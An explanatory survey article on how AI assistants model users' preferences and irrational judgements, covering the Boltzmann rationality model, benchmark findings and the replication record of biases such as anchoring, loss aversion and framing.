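# How AI systems should model user irrationality and inconsistency in judgement

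## What does it mean for an assistant to model an irrational user?

An AI assistant models its user whenever its answer depends on an assumption about what that person knows, wants or is likely to get wrong. The assumption may be written as an explicit formula or be implicit in behaviour a language model learned in training. Work on the subject draws on psychology and economics, which study how people judge and choose, and on computer science, where researchers try to infer people's goals from their behaviour.

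A traveller asks an agent (an assistant that can act, here by making bookings) for the cheapest flight to New York. The agent finds a fare of $420 with a 19-hour layover and another of $465 with a two-hour layover, and books the first. That is what the traveller asked for, but whether it is what they wanted depends on things the request leaves out. A student with $430 in the bank may have meant "cheapest" literally. Someone else may have assumed the layover would be bearable, or may not have noticed that a night in an airport hotel would use up the $45 saving.

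Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several things an assistant could follow, including a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, and the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed. For the traveller, these can lead to different flights. Following the instruction means choosing the $420 fare, but the traveller's history of choosing short connections counts against it. Working out the intention behind the instruction isn't enough either, since, as Gabriel points out, intentions can themselves be misinformed or irrational.

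Whatever the agent does, it has to guess something about the traveller. If it books the $420 flight, it treats 17 hours of the traveller's time as worth less than $45, and if it books the other, it treats them as worth more. Even if it asks the traveller, it assumes that the traveller knows the answer and would rather be asked than left alone.

A language model's assumptions about its user can be partly inspected. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three small open models read conversations and answer multiple-choice questions about the user, such as their gender, education and trust in AI. They then trained a compressed code of 128 numbers that let a second copy of the model, which had not seen the conversation, give the same answers. Editing the code changed the answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an edit towards a different value of an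 attribute flipped 78% of the answers about that attribute, compared with 13% for a random edit of the same size. In one illustration, lowering the user's inferred income from middle to low shifts the model's travel recommendations towards cheaper options. However, the edits also flipped answers about other attributes 37% of the time, and the code holds the model's estimate of the user, which may be wrong.

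People who design tests of assistants also have to make assumptions about the user. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) puts chat assistants in conversation with simulated users, and one of its tasks comes from *UserBench* (2025), a travel-planning test whose simulated users hint at their preferences as they talk and seldom state them outright. In this task, the user wants the cheapest flight and hotel that fit those preferences for a trip from New York to Florence. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, named the cheapest matching hotel and the cheapest flight with a moderate connection, but recorded neither as its choice. It earned no reward because the scoring rule credits only recorded choices. *PersonaChatBench* counts this as a case where leaving the choice open served the traveller, so the scoring rule was based on the wrong model of the user.

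### Preferences, beliefs, choices and rewards

A preference is what a person would rather have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to someone and ranks one thing against another. A belief is what the person takes to be true, for instance that the fare includes a checked bag. A choice is what the person does, and it results from their preferences and beliefs, plus any errors in getting from those to an action.

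It is safer for a designer of assistants to treat a user's choices as evidence of preferences than as the preferences themselves. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states, but economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a preference is simply whatever someone chooses, nobody can choose against their own preferences, so no choice can be a mistake. If choices are evidence, a revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses, and a stated preference is one that the person puts into words.

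A reward function is a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how much a person values it. It might give 5 to the $465 flight and 3 to the $420 one. Numbers are convenient to compute with, but any two of them can be compared, whereas a person may have no ranking of two options. Sometimes a little reflection would produce one. In other cases, reflection could lead to any of several rankings, or never lead to one because the person cannot put the options' advantages on one scale. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to reward functions partly for this reason, but grant that much of their usefulness comes from being compact.

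### Why a request can miss what a person wants

Four causes are worth keeping apart, since each calls for a different remedy:

- Missing information: the traveller does not know that the cheap fare means a night in the airport, or the agent does not know that the traveller has a meeting the next morning.
- Bias, an error that leans in a predictable direction: the traveller underestimates, trip after trip, how tiring a long layover will be.
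- Noise, unwanted scatter in choices that should be the same: the traveller accepts the layover on Tuesday and refuses it on Thursday, though nothing relevant has changed.
- Context-dependence, a change caused by wording, order or the other options on offer when these should not matter: the traveller takes the long layover when the site calls it "$45 cheaper" and refuses it when the site calls the other flight "only $45 more".

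Missing information is the most ordinary of these and doesn't require irrationality. *AcCoRD* (2026) tests agents on shopping and travel tasks in which simulated users leave preferences unstated, hold some only weakly, or ask for things that do not exist. Some preferences form only during the conversation, as when a traveller sees a fare with checked luggage and realises they need it. Asking beforehand could not have revealed that preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested and since superseded, satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time.

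In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony define bias as the average error in a set of judgements and noise as the variability of the errors. When several people estimate how long a kitchen renovation will take, their shared optimism is bias and the spread of their estimates is noise. Noise also occurs within one person, who may give a different answer when they see the same question again and don't recognise it. Variability counts as noise only if it is unwanted. A traveller who accepts long layovers on holiday but refuses them on business trips isn't noisy, because the trips differ in a way that is relevant to the choice.

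*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, a book extract published on Maria Shriver's site, compares judgements to shots at a target. Someone looking at the back of the target can see how widely the shots scatter, but can't tell how far off-centre they are because the bull's-eye is hidden. An assistant is in a similar position. It can learn from repeated bookings that a traveller is erratic, but to learn that the traveller is biased, it also needs some independent idea of what the traveller was aiming for.

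Context-dependence overlaps with the other categories. Kahneman counts it as noise when the sentences judges give vary with the outside temperature, but someone who had recorded the temperature would see a pattern. Whether a variation looks random or systematic often depends on what the observer recorded.

What "should not matter" is also open to dispute. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* distinguishes errors, which violate a rational norm but may turn up only in contrived experiments, from mistakes, which happen in natural conditions and have consequences. People who respond to wording in a laboratory may be using a habit that serves them well outside it. If a travel site usually lists its most reliable connections first, a traveller influenced by the order is using information about reliability.

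### Two standards of rationality

Calling a judgement irrational means holding it to a standard. Two common standards are coherence (whether a person's judgements are consistent with each other) and correspondence, or accuracy (whether they match the facts). *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction* (Polonioli, 2015) traces both to the psychologist Kenneth Hammond.

Three coherence rules matter most for choices. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence requires that the ranking of two options not change when a third is added, or when both options gain the same chance of some other outcome. The third rule is that equivalent descriptions should get the same answer, so "20% off $420" and "$84 off $420" should be equally attractive.

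The traveller's preferences could easily violate transitivity if there were also a direct flight at $510. They might prefer the $420 fare to the $465 one because it saves $45, and the $465 fare to the $510 one for the same reason, but still choose the direct flight over the $420 one because saving $90 isn't worth a 19-hour layover.

The classic argument that such a cycle is irrational is the money pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector with cyclic preferences who pays ten cents each time she swaps for a stamp she likes better. After three swaps she has her original stamp back and is thirty cents poorer. The argument is weak as a description of real danger. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), searched the literature and found 107 articles on the subject, none of which showed anyone being continually exploited in this way.

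Coherence also doesn't guarantee truth. Arkes and colleagues point out that someone who assigns a 99% probability to HIV not causing AIDS and 1% to HIV causing it is coherent but disastrously wrong. Someone who assigns 99.9% to HIV causing AIDS and 1% to HIV not causing it is incoherent, because the probabilities add up to more than 100%, but is much closer to the truth.

Probability theory provides standards for both coherence and accuracy. Its rules determine how a person's probabilities must fit together and, once the facts supply the inputs, what the right answer is. If each of two connecting flights runs late 30% of the time, independently of the other, the chance that at least one is late is 51%, so a traveller who guesses 30% is inaccurate. Preferences cannot be inaccurate in this way because, as Polonioli notes, only beliefs can be true or false of the world. An agent can show a traveller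 that the fare excludes luggage, but no fact can refute a liking for window seats.

That leaves coherence as the main test for preferences, but it can reveal an inconsistency without identifying the mistake. Reversing any one of the traveller's three comparisons would restore transitivity, so transitivity alone can't determine which one to reverse. Similarly, when a person answers differently under two wordings, the difference doesn't show which answer was the error. The person may be able to identify it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck paid experimental subjects to report which rules they wanted their decisions to obey, had them choose between lotteries, and then let them reconsider any choices that broke those rules. Many wanted to follow the rules and revised their choices to fit.

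Rationality can also be judged by other standards. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, surveyed the definitions used in AI, economics, philosophy and psychology and found none that serves every purpose. Herbert Simon's bounded rationality, for example, allows for limited time and knowledge, with people taking the first option that meets some threshold. A traveller who books the first tolerable flight on the page isn't optimising but may still be acting sensibly. "Irrational" is therefore best used only for particular judgements and choices, with the standard named, and in this sense any ordinary person is an irrational user.

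### The Boltzmann model

To learn from fallible choices, a designer needs some rule that connects what people value to what they do. The usual one is the Boltzmann model, which takes its name from a formula in statistical physics. It makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(βr), where r is the option's reward. With two options, A and B, this becomes:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

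The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they pick the better option more often, until they do so almost every time.

| Reward difference | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 62% | 73% | 99% |
| 2 | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 50% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |

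The formula depends only on the product of β and the reward difference, so 73% and 88% each appear twice. Doubling β while halving every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an assistant cannot distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones from their choices alone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which covers training models on people's judgements of their answers, notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward function, meaning some rewards known in advance. The common practice is to set β to 1.

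The value of β determines how much an agent should conclude from one choice. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the traveller minds layovers and values the $465 flight more by 2, or doesn't mind them and values the $420 flight more by 1. The traveller then books the $420 flight. At β = 1, that booking had a 12% chance under the first possibility and a 73% chance under the second, so the agent should now be about 86% confident that the traveller doesn't mind layovers. At β = 5 the agent would be almost certain, and at β = 0.2 it would be only 58% confident. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that setting β too high is particularly harmful, which is consistent with these numbers, because the agent then treats even a mistaken choice as strong evidence of what the traveller wants.

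The formula does not account for systematic errors. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a fixed β treats departures from a person's rewards as uniform random noise. Bias, unlike noise, does not average out over many choices. If the traveller books the long layover five times, each time underestimating how tired they will be, the agent at β = 1 grows more confident with every booking and ends up with odds of more than 8,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong conclusion, that they do not mind. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example from a simulated grid, where a short-sighted walker heads for a nearby reward because it cannot see a better one further off. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model concludes that the nearby reward must be nearly as good as the distant one.

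The formula also makes errors rarer as the difference in value between the options grows. With β at 1, the worse option is chosen 27% of the time at a difference of 1 and only 2% at a difference of 4. Some errors follow this pattern, but a mis-click is as likely between a good flight and a dreadful one as between two similar ones, and some researchers use a constant error rate instead. The formula also has no term for wording or order. With three or more options, it keeps the odds between A and B the same whatever else is on the list, which rules out one form of context-dependence by assumption.

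The Boltzmann model is still useful. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* also reports that it can approximate many known biases if β is learned from data, and it remains the baseline that richer models have to improve on. A harder question is how far an assistant can distinguish preferences from errors at all by observing behaviour.

### Three tasks for an assistant

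An assistant uses its model of the user differently in different tasks. When a traveller asks for the "cheapest flight", the assistant infers intent by working out what they want from those words and whatever else it knows. It responds to a mistake when the traveller says something false or is about to do something they would want to undo, such as booking a fare without luggage because they think it includes a bag. It supports a decision by helping the traveller choose when they haven't yet decided.

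Each kind of agent has to handle the same bias differently. Suppose the traveller underestimates how tiring layovers are. An agent that infers intent should give less weight to the past bookings. An agent that responds to mistakes has to judge whether booking a layover is a mistake or just reflects a preference for saving money, and whether to mention it. An agent that lays out the two flights for comparison has to list either price or arrival time first, and the order may affect which flight the traveller chooses.

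## Which biases in human judgement are well established?

An agent should correct for a traveller's bias only if there is some evidence that the bias exists. Independent researchers have replicated most of the textbook biases, though usually with smaller effects than first reported. Several also depend heavily on how the question is asked or who is answering.

Many published findings in the social and behavioural sciences fail to replicate, which is a reason for caution about reported biases. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive findings from 164 papers. The typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, yet only 49% of the papers replicated. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10.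 Some shrinkage was bound to occur because the team selected only positive results, which include some lucky overestimates. The replication rate also depends on how success is judged, and ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 criteria.

Research on judgement and decisions has a similar replication record. *Replications in Judgment and Decision Making* (Sobków, Jurewicz and Traczyk, 2025) reviewed more than 100 replications, of which 44% succeeded and another 25% partly succeeded. Many of the classic heuristics and biases replicated, while the failures included priming, where a passing cue supposedly changes behaviour. FORRT's crowdsourced catalogue, *Reversals & Replications*, includes a priming experiment in which people who had been thinking about professors did 13% better at trivia. In a replication with 4,493 people, the difference was 0.02%. *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, a 2014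 project, repeated 13 effects in 36 samples, and success depended more on the effect than on the sample or setting. A designer therefore has to check the evidence for each bias rather than discount them all at the same rate.

### Estimates and beliefs

Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgements to move towards a number they have just considered. In an example from *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, people who first decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 70 miles give a median estimate of 300 miles, while those who first consider 2,000 miles say 1,500. Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, pooled 2,601 effect sizes and found an average effect of 0.83 standard deviations, which stays large after they allow for publication bias. The effect shrinks, sometimes to nothing, when the number is random, when it merely appears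 nearby, or when people have an incentive to be accurate. *Anchoring in Economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept, reports a moderate effect, smaller than in early experiments. A traveller who sees "$900" crossed out beside a $465 fare may well be swayed by it, but the $900 isn't random, and a higher usual price is some evidence about the flight.

Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common something is. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had people read personality sketches, telling some that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers and others that the proportions were reversed. Both sets of readers gave almost the same odds that a given man was an engineer.

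People make the same error with medical tests. Suppose 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test detects 80% of cancers but also flags 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive then has about an 8% chance of having cancer, far lower than most people guess. This is easier to see with counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. So do 95 of the 990 healthy women, which means only 8 of the 103 positive results are correct. McDowell and Jacobs (2017), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning*, pooled 226 results and found that using counts raised the share of correct answers from about 4% to about 24%, which still left about three-quarters of answers wrong.

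Moore and Healy's *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008) separates three meanings of "overconfidence": overrating your own performance, ranking yourself too high against others, and being too sure that your answer is accurate. Excessive certainty is the most consistent of these. When Alpert and Raiffa asked students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, about 43% of the answers fell outside the ranges, instead of the expected 2%. The other two kinds can reverse depending on how hard the task is. On hard tasks, people tend to overrate their own score but believe that they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they tend to do the opposite.

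Confirmation bias also covers several habits. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason asked 29 students to discover the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6 by proposing sequences of their own. Most proposed sequences that fitted their first guess, such as 8, 10, 12. The rule was any increasing numbers, and only six students found it without first announcing a wrong one. Another habit, preferring to read what one already agrees with, is closer to an assistant's work. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 studies with nearly 8,000 participants and found a preference of 0.36 standard deviations for information that supported people's existing views. The preference tended to reverse when opposing information helped people reach a goal, so a traveller may ignore criticism of a favourite airline but still read the reviews that warn about missed connections.

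### Costs already paid and costs put off

People commit the sunk-cost fallacy when they let money already spent affect a decision it should no longer influence. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, gave some buyers of theatre season tickets an unexpected discount. In the first half of the season, those who had paid full price went to about 4.1 plays and the others to about 3.3, but the difference faded in the second half. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* asked people to imagine holding a free or paid-for ticket to a football game on a freezing day, and found a sunk-cost effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. The effect is less reliable when people play for money. Friedman and colleagues (2007), in *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, ran a treasure-hunting game under many conditions and found only a small and erratic effect.

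Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now, so that people's later choices differ from their plans. In *Working over Time* (2015), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger had people divide tedious tasks between two dates. When asked again on the first date, they assigned about 9% less work to that day than they had planned. The same people showed little present bias over money, perhaps because a payment that arrives today need not be spent today. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) found present bias on average across 220 estimates from 28 articles, but its size varied widely, mainly depending on whether the reward was money. An assistant can therefore more safely assume present bias in decisions about chores and temptations than in decisions about payment dates.

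### Prospect theory

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 and revised it in 1992. It measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what the person has now or expects, and replaces each probability with a decision weight.

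In prospect theory, a gain of x has the value x^α, and a loss of x has the value −λx^α. When α is below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. λ measures loss aversion, and when it is above 1, losses count for more than equal gains. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman estimated α at 0.88 and λ at 2.25 from the choices of 25 graduate students. With those estimates, winning $100 has a value of about 58 and losing $100 has a value of about −129.

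Tversky and Kahneman (1992) modelled the weight people give to the probability p of a gain as w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), and estimated γ at 0.61.

| Stated chance of a gain | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision weight | 6% | 19% | 42% | 71% | 91% |

People thus give small chances too much weight and large ones too little. Together with the value function, this produces a fourfold pattern. People take risks for unlikely gains, as with lottery tickets, and pay to avoid unlikely losses, as with insurance. When the gains or losses are likely, the pattern reverses, and people prefer a sure gain but gamble to avoid a loss. This pattern applies when people are told the odds. When they learn the odds by trying the options repeatedly, they tend to give rare events too little weight, as Hertwig and colleagues showed in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect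 of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004).

### A pair of choices that breaks expected utility theory

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised choices in which sensible people contradict expected utility theory. Kahneman and Tversky used a simple relative of his example, the common-ratio pair, with amounts in Israeli pounds:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | 3,000 for certain | 80% chance of 4,000 |
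| Choice 2 | 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 |

In Choice 1, 80% of people took the certain 3,000. In Choice 2, 65% took the chance of 4,000. So at least 45% did both.

No utility function allows this combination. If the utility of winning nothing is zero, preferring the certain 3,000 means that u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Preferring the riskier option in Choice 2 means that 0.20 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000), and dividing both sides by 0.25 gives 0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000). These two inequalities contradict each other, however cautious the person is. Choice 2 is Choice 1 preceded by a 75% chance of getting nothing, and under the independence rule, adding that chance should not change which option the person prefers.

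Prospect theory permits the pattern because an outcome's decision weight falls sharply when it stops being certain. Cutting a probability from 100% to 80% reduces the weight from 1 to 0.61, while cutting it from 25% to 20% reduces the weight only from 0.29 to 0.26. If 3,000 has a value of 1, then 4,000 has a value of about 1.29. In Choice 1 the gamble is worth 0.61 × 1.29, or about 0.8, which is less than the certain option's 1. In Choice 2 it is worth 0.26 × 1.29, or about 0.34, which is more than the alternative's 0.29.

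Experience with money does not remove such violations. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers a related pair of bets on the stock market, and 53% broke the independence rule. However, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reviewed 81 experiments on Allais's original type of problem and called the effect fragile. It appears mostly with large hypothetical prizes and reverses with some sets of odds.

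Prospect theory as a whole has replicated well. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put 17 of the 20 questions from 1979 to 4,098 people in 19 countries. Of 13 contrasts between questions, 12 replicated, including the common-ratio pair, although 77% of the effects on single questions were smaller than in the original. People now split almost evenly on Choice 2, but the shift between the two choices remained. The reflection effect, in which people who avoid risk for gains seek it for losses, was the weakest part, replicating in 73% of the tests across questions and countries.

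The same data support prospect theory less strongly when analysed person by person. Prospect theory was consistent with 91% of the choices, but expected utility theory was also consistent with 44%. The most common number of contrasts on which a person followed prospect theory and violated expected utility theory was five. In an earlier replication that Ruggeri and colleagues discuss, the most common number was two, and nobody showed all nine patterns tested.

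### How common is loss aversion?

The figure of 2.25 for λ has proved a little high. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.96. The blog Healthcare Economist (2024) lists two smaller reviews with lower results, 1.31 from 17 studies of gambles and 1.49 to 1.73 from 33 studies of consumers' brand choices. All of these are above 1, so the average participant weighed losses more heavily than gains, though many of the participants were students.

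Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2025), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, offered people an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. The gamble loses a dollar on average, so a loss-averse person should refuse it. It was accepted by 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh and 60% of a representative sample of 1,000 US adults. The 87 economists who forecast the results were nearly right about the students but expected the public to behave the same way. Using a longer series of questions, Chapman and colleagues classified 47% to 57% of the adults in three representative samples as loss tolerant, meaning that they weighed losses less than equal gains (λ below 1), compared with 16% to 32% of students.

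A general love of gambling does not explain the difference. Only 39% of the representative sample preferred a 50% chance of $15 to a sure $5.90, a smaller share than among students. Earlier studies may also have overlooked loss-tolerant people. People reveal loss tolerance by accepting gambles that lose money on average, and some well-known studies offered no such gambles.

Differences of this kind can hide an effect in the overall average. *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,524 people, about a quarter of whom weighed gains more heavily than losses. In one experiment, people chose how many rows of blurry Greek text to transcribe. They had a 50% chance of being paid by the row; otherwise they would get $20 or nothing, however much they did. The experimenters made the $20 either likely or unlikely.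 If people judge gains and losses against what they expect, a likely $20 should make loss-averse people work more and gain-seeking people work less. The two groups did respond differently, and in one experiment the gain-seeking group moved in the opposite direction on average. The overall average alone would have shown little or no effect.

### Does probability weighting reflect taste or miscalculation?

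People overweight small chances, and an assistant needs to know why, because it should respect a taste for long shots but might reasonably correct a miscalculation. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, described sets of 100 boxes to people, for example with $25 in 10 of them and nothing in the rest. In the lottery version, they would get the contents of one random box. In the other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, they would get the average of all 100, a certain $2.50. People overpriced both in much the same way. Since a mirror involves no risk, Oprea concluded that much of the pattern comes from the difficulty of working out what each version is worth.

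Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, attribute the original result to a confusing experiment. Three-quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among those who got every question right, the median price for a mirror equalled its payout, while prices for lotteries still showed the pattern that prospect theory predicts. A post on the research-methods blog Data Colada explains how confusion can look like probability weighting. Someone who names random prices between $0 and $25 will usually overprice a 10% chance of $25, which is worth $2.50 on average, and underprice a 90% chance, which is worth $22.50.

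Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, points out that the mean price of a mirror still shows the pattern among people who made no comprehension errors. Both sides can be right about the numbers if slightly more than half of these participants price mirrors correctly and most of the others err in the same direction, because the median then shows no bias but the mean does. Miscalculation then explains part of the pattern, but probably not all of it, because people also take long shots when they choose between a gamble and a sure amount, where random answers would push the result towards an even split.

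### Gigerenzer's objection and the Linda problem

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for more than three decades that many supposed biases are sensible responses that experimenters have misread. On this view, researchers often apply a rule of logic or probability without asking whether it fits the question as people understood it. In conversation, people assume that a speaker gives details because they are relevant. They also learn about chance from the cases they encounter in daily life, so they handle counts better than percentages.

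Experimenters can also create a bias by picking unusual questions. In *Probabilistic Mental Models* (1991), Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting asked people which of two German cities was larger and how sure they were. People were overconfident on trickier general-knowledge questions, but not when the cities were chosen at random. Simple rules that ignore information can also predict better than elaborate ones when data are scarce. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig found that incoherent preferences do no harm outside the laboratory, and an assistant has little reason to correct a harmless bias.

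The Linda problem is the best-known test for the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked whether it was more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. In their 1983 paper, 85% of 142 students chose the second option, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

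Gigerenzer argues that people rate "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller" because they take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", or take "bank teller" to imply one who isn't a feminist. If so, clearer wording should reduce the error, and it does. When Klaus Fiedler asked in 1988 how many of 100 people like Linda fitted each description, the share making the error fell from 91% to 22%.

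Kahneman and Tversky could accept that result, since they had reported a similar drop for a question about heart attacks. In their view, counting makes it obvious that one group contains the other, and people who need that help were making a real mistake without it. They had also tried to remove the ambiguity by rewording the first option as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", but 57% of people still made the error.

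A dice version of the Linda problem removes most of the language. The die has four green faces and two red ones, and a player wins $25 if a chosen sequence turns up within 20 rolls. One option is red-green-red-red-red, and another is the same sequence with a green added at the front. The longer sequence cannot be more likely, because it contains the shorter one, but 65% of 125 students playing for real money bet on the longer one. They probably chose it because it has more green in it.

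In 2001, Kahneman ran experiments with Ralph Hertwig, who shared Gigerenzer's view, and Barbara Mellers served as arbiter. Asking for counts did not by itself remove the conjunction error, but the error disappeared when they also used Hertwig's clearer phrases and dropped the unrelated items from the list. Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated part of this work in 2021 with 1,032 people. They found the error for Linda but not for a second character, James, and ambiguity in the word "and" did not explain it.

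Gigerenzer's critique therefore refutes the claim that people cannot reason about probability, but it does not show that the errors are only artefacts. Questions often reach an assistant in the disputed wording. A traveller who decides that "a delay because of snow" sounds likelier than "a delay" doesn't first think about 100 similar trips.

### From an average to one user

| Bias | Main evidence on size | Weak or absent when |
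|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.83 standard deviations; 2,601 effect sizes (Schley and Weingarten) | the number is random or incidental |
| Base-rate neglect | 4% correct with percentages, 24% with counts (McDowell and Jacobs) | the problem uses counts or diagrams |
| Conjunction fallacy | 85% of 142 students; found again for Linda among 1,032 people | people count cases and the wording is clear |
| Overconfidence | 43% of answers outside 98% ranges (Alpert and Raiffa) | questions are typical and the answer is one of two options |
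| Confirmation bias in reading | 0.36 standard deviations; 91 studies (Hart and colleagues) | opposing information serves a goal |
| Sunk cost | about 0.3 standard deviations; 36 samples (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*) | people play a repeated game for money |
| Present bias | 9% less work than planned (Augenblick and colleagues) | the reward is money |
| Loss aversion | mean λ of 1.96; 607 estimates (Brown and colleagues) | about half of US adults (Chapman and colleagues) |
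| Probability weighting and Allais-type choices | 12 of 13 prospect theory contrasts; 4,098 people (Ruggeri and colleagues) | people learn odds by experience; for Allais-type choices, prizes are small |

Even a large average effect is only weak evidence about one person. If estimates follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.83 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen person who saw the high anchor gives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who saw the low one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. For sunk cost, with an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, the corresponding figure is 58%.

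Knowing a user's background gives limited help in predicting their biases. Researchers have had little success finding personality traits that predict who is most prone to anchoring. High cognitive ability does not necessarily mean less bias either. Chapman and colleagues found that people with high cognitive ability were more often loss averse and people with low ability more often loss tolerant, both of which depart from neutrality. Countries also differ in some respects. In the prospect theory replication, the share of contrasts that held ranged from 77% to 100% across countries. Anlló, Bavard and colleagues, in *Comparing experience and description based economic preferences across 11 countries*, found that choices between described gambles varied more with culture than choices people learned from experience.

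An assistant should therefore treat an average as a starting guess, and abandon it more quickly when people vary widely. An assistant that treated every user as loss averse would be wrong about roughly half of US adults. It would do better to start undecided and learn from what the user does. This is feasible because a person's attitude to losses is fairly stable, at least over the six months that Chapman and colleagues studied.

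How much certainty an assistant needs also depends on what it is deciding. The average effect is enough to decide how to present a risk to everyone, since counts will help more people than percentages will and rarely hurt anyone. But the average is almost no help in deciding whether a particular traveller is refusing a non-refundable fare out of loss aversion or good sense. For that, the assistant would need to know how likely the traveller is to cancel.

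## How much do people's answers change with wording, options and occasion?

An assistant that knows how people are biased on average still has to decide how far to trust a particular user's answer. People may answer differently when someone rewords the question, adds an option or asks again on another day. Even a consistent answer can be a rough guess if the question was hard.

### Wording

A problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981 is the standard demonstration of framing, the effect of wording on choice. Participants read that a disease would kill 600 people unless the government acted, and they chose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. About 70% chose the certain option. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first,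 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only about 20% of this group chose the certain option. Prospect theory explains the difference by assuming that the first group thinks of the outcomes as gains and the second as losses.

Many researchers have repeated this experiment, and the effect is real but about half as large. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports a gap of 22 percentage points across more than 40 studies of similar problems, compared with about 50 in the original. Other kinds of framing have much smaller effects. Whether a message stresses the benefits of acting or the costs of not acting changes its persuasiveness by only about 0.1 standard deviations.

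Some replications have failed outright. For *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Gaines (2025) gave 1,000 Americans a version about Covid restrictions in autumn 2020 and found a gap of about 5 points. Most of the other replications from that year found a clear effect, and in Gaines's survey the gap was about 20 points among the 134 people who knew someone who had died. These results weigh against the idea that people think harder about a disease they are living through, though the group of 134 was too small to settle the matter.

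Part of the effect comes from what the usual wording leaves out. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and some readers take it to mean at least 200. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) tested 1,697 US adults on four scenarios of this kind. With the usual wording, 24% took the gamble when they read about gains and 48% when they read about losses. When both options spelled out the good and bad outcomes in full, the figures were 25% and 35%. Full descriptions removed more than half of the effect, though earlier, smaller studies had suggested they would remove all of it.

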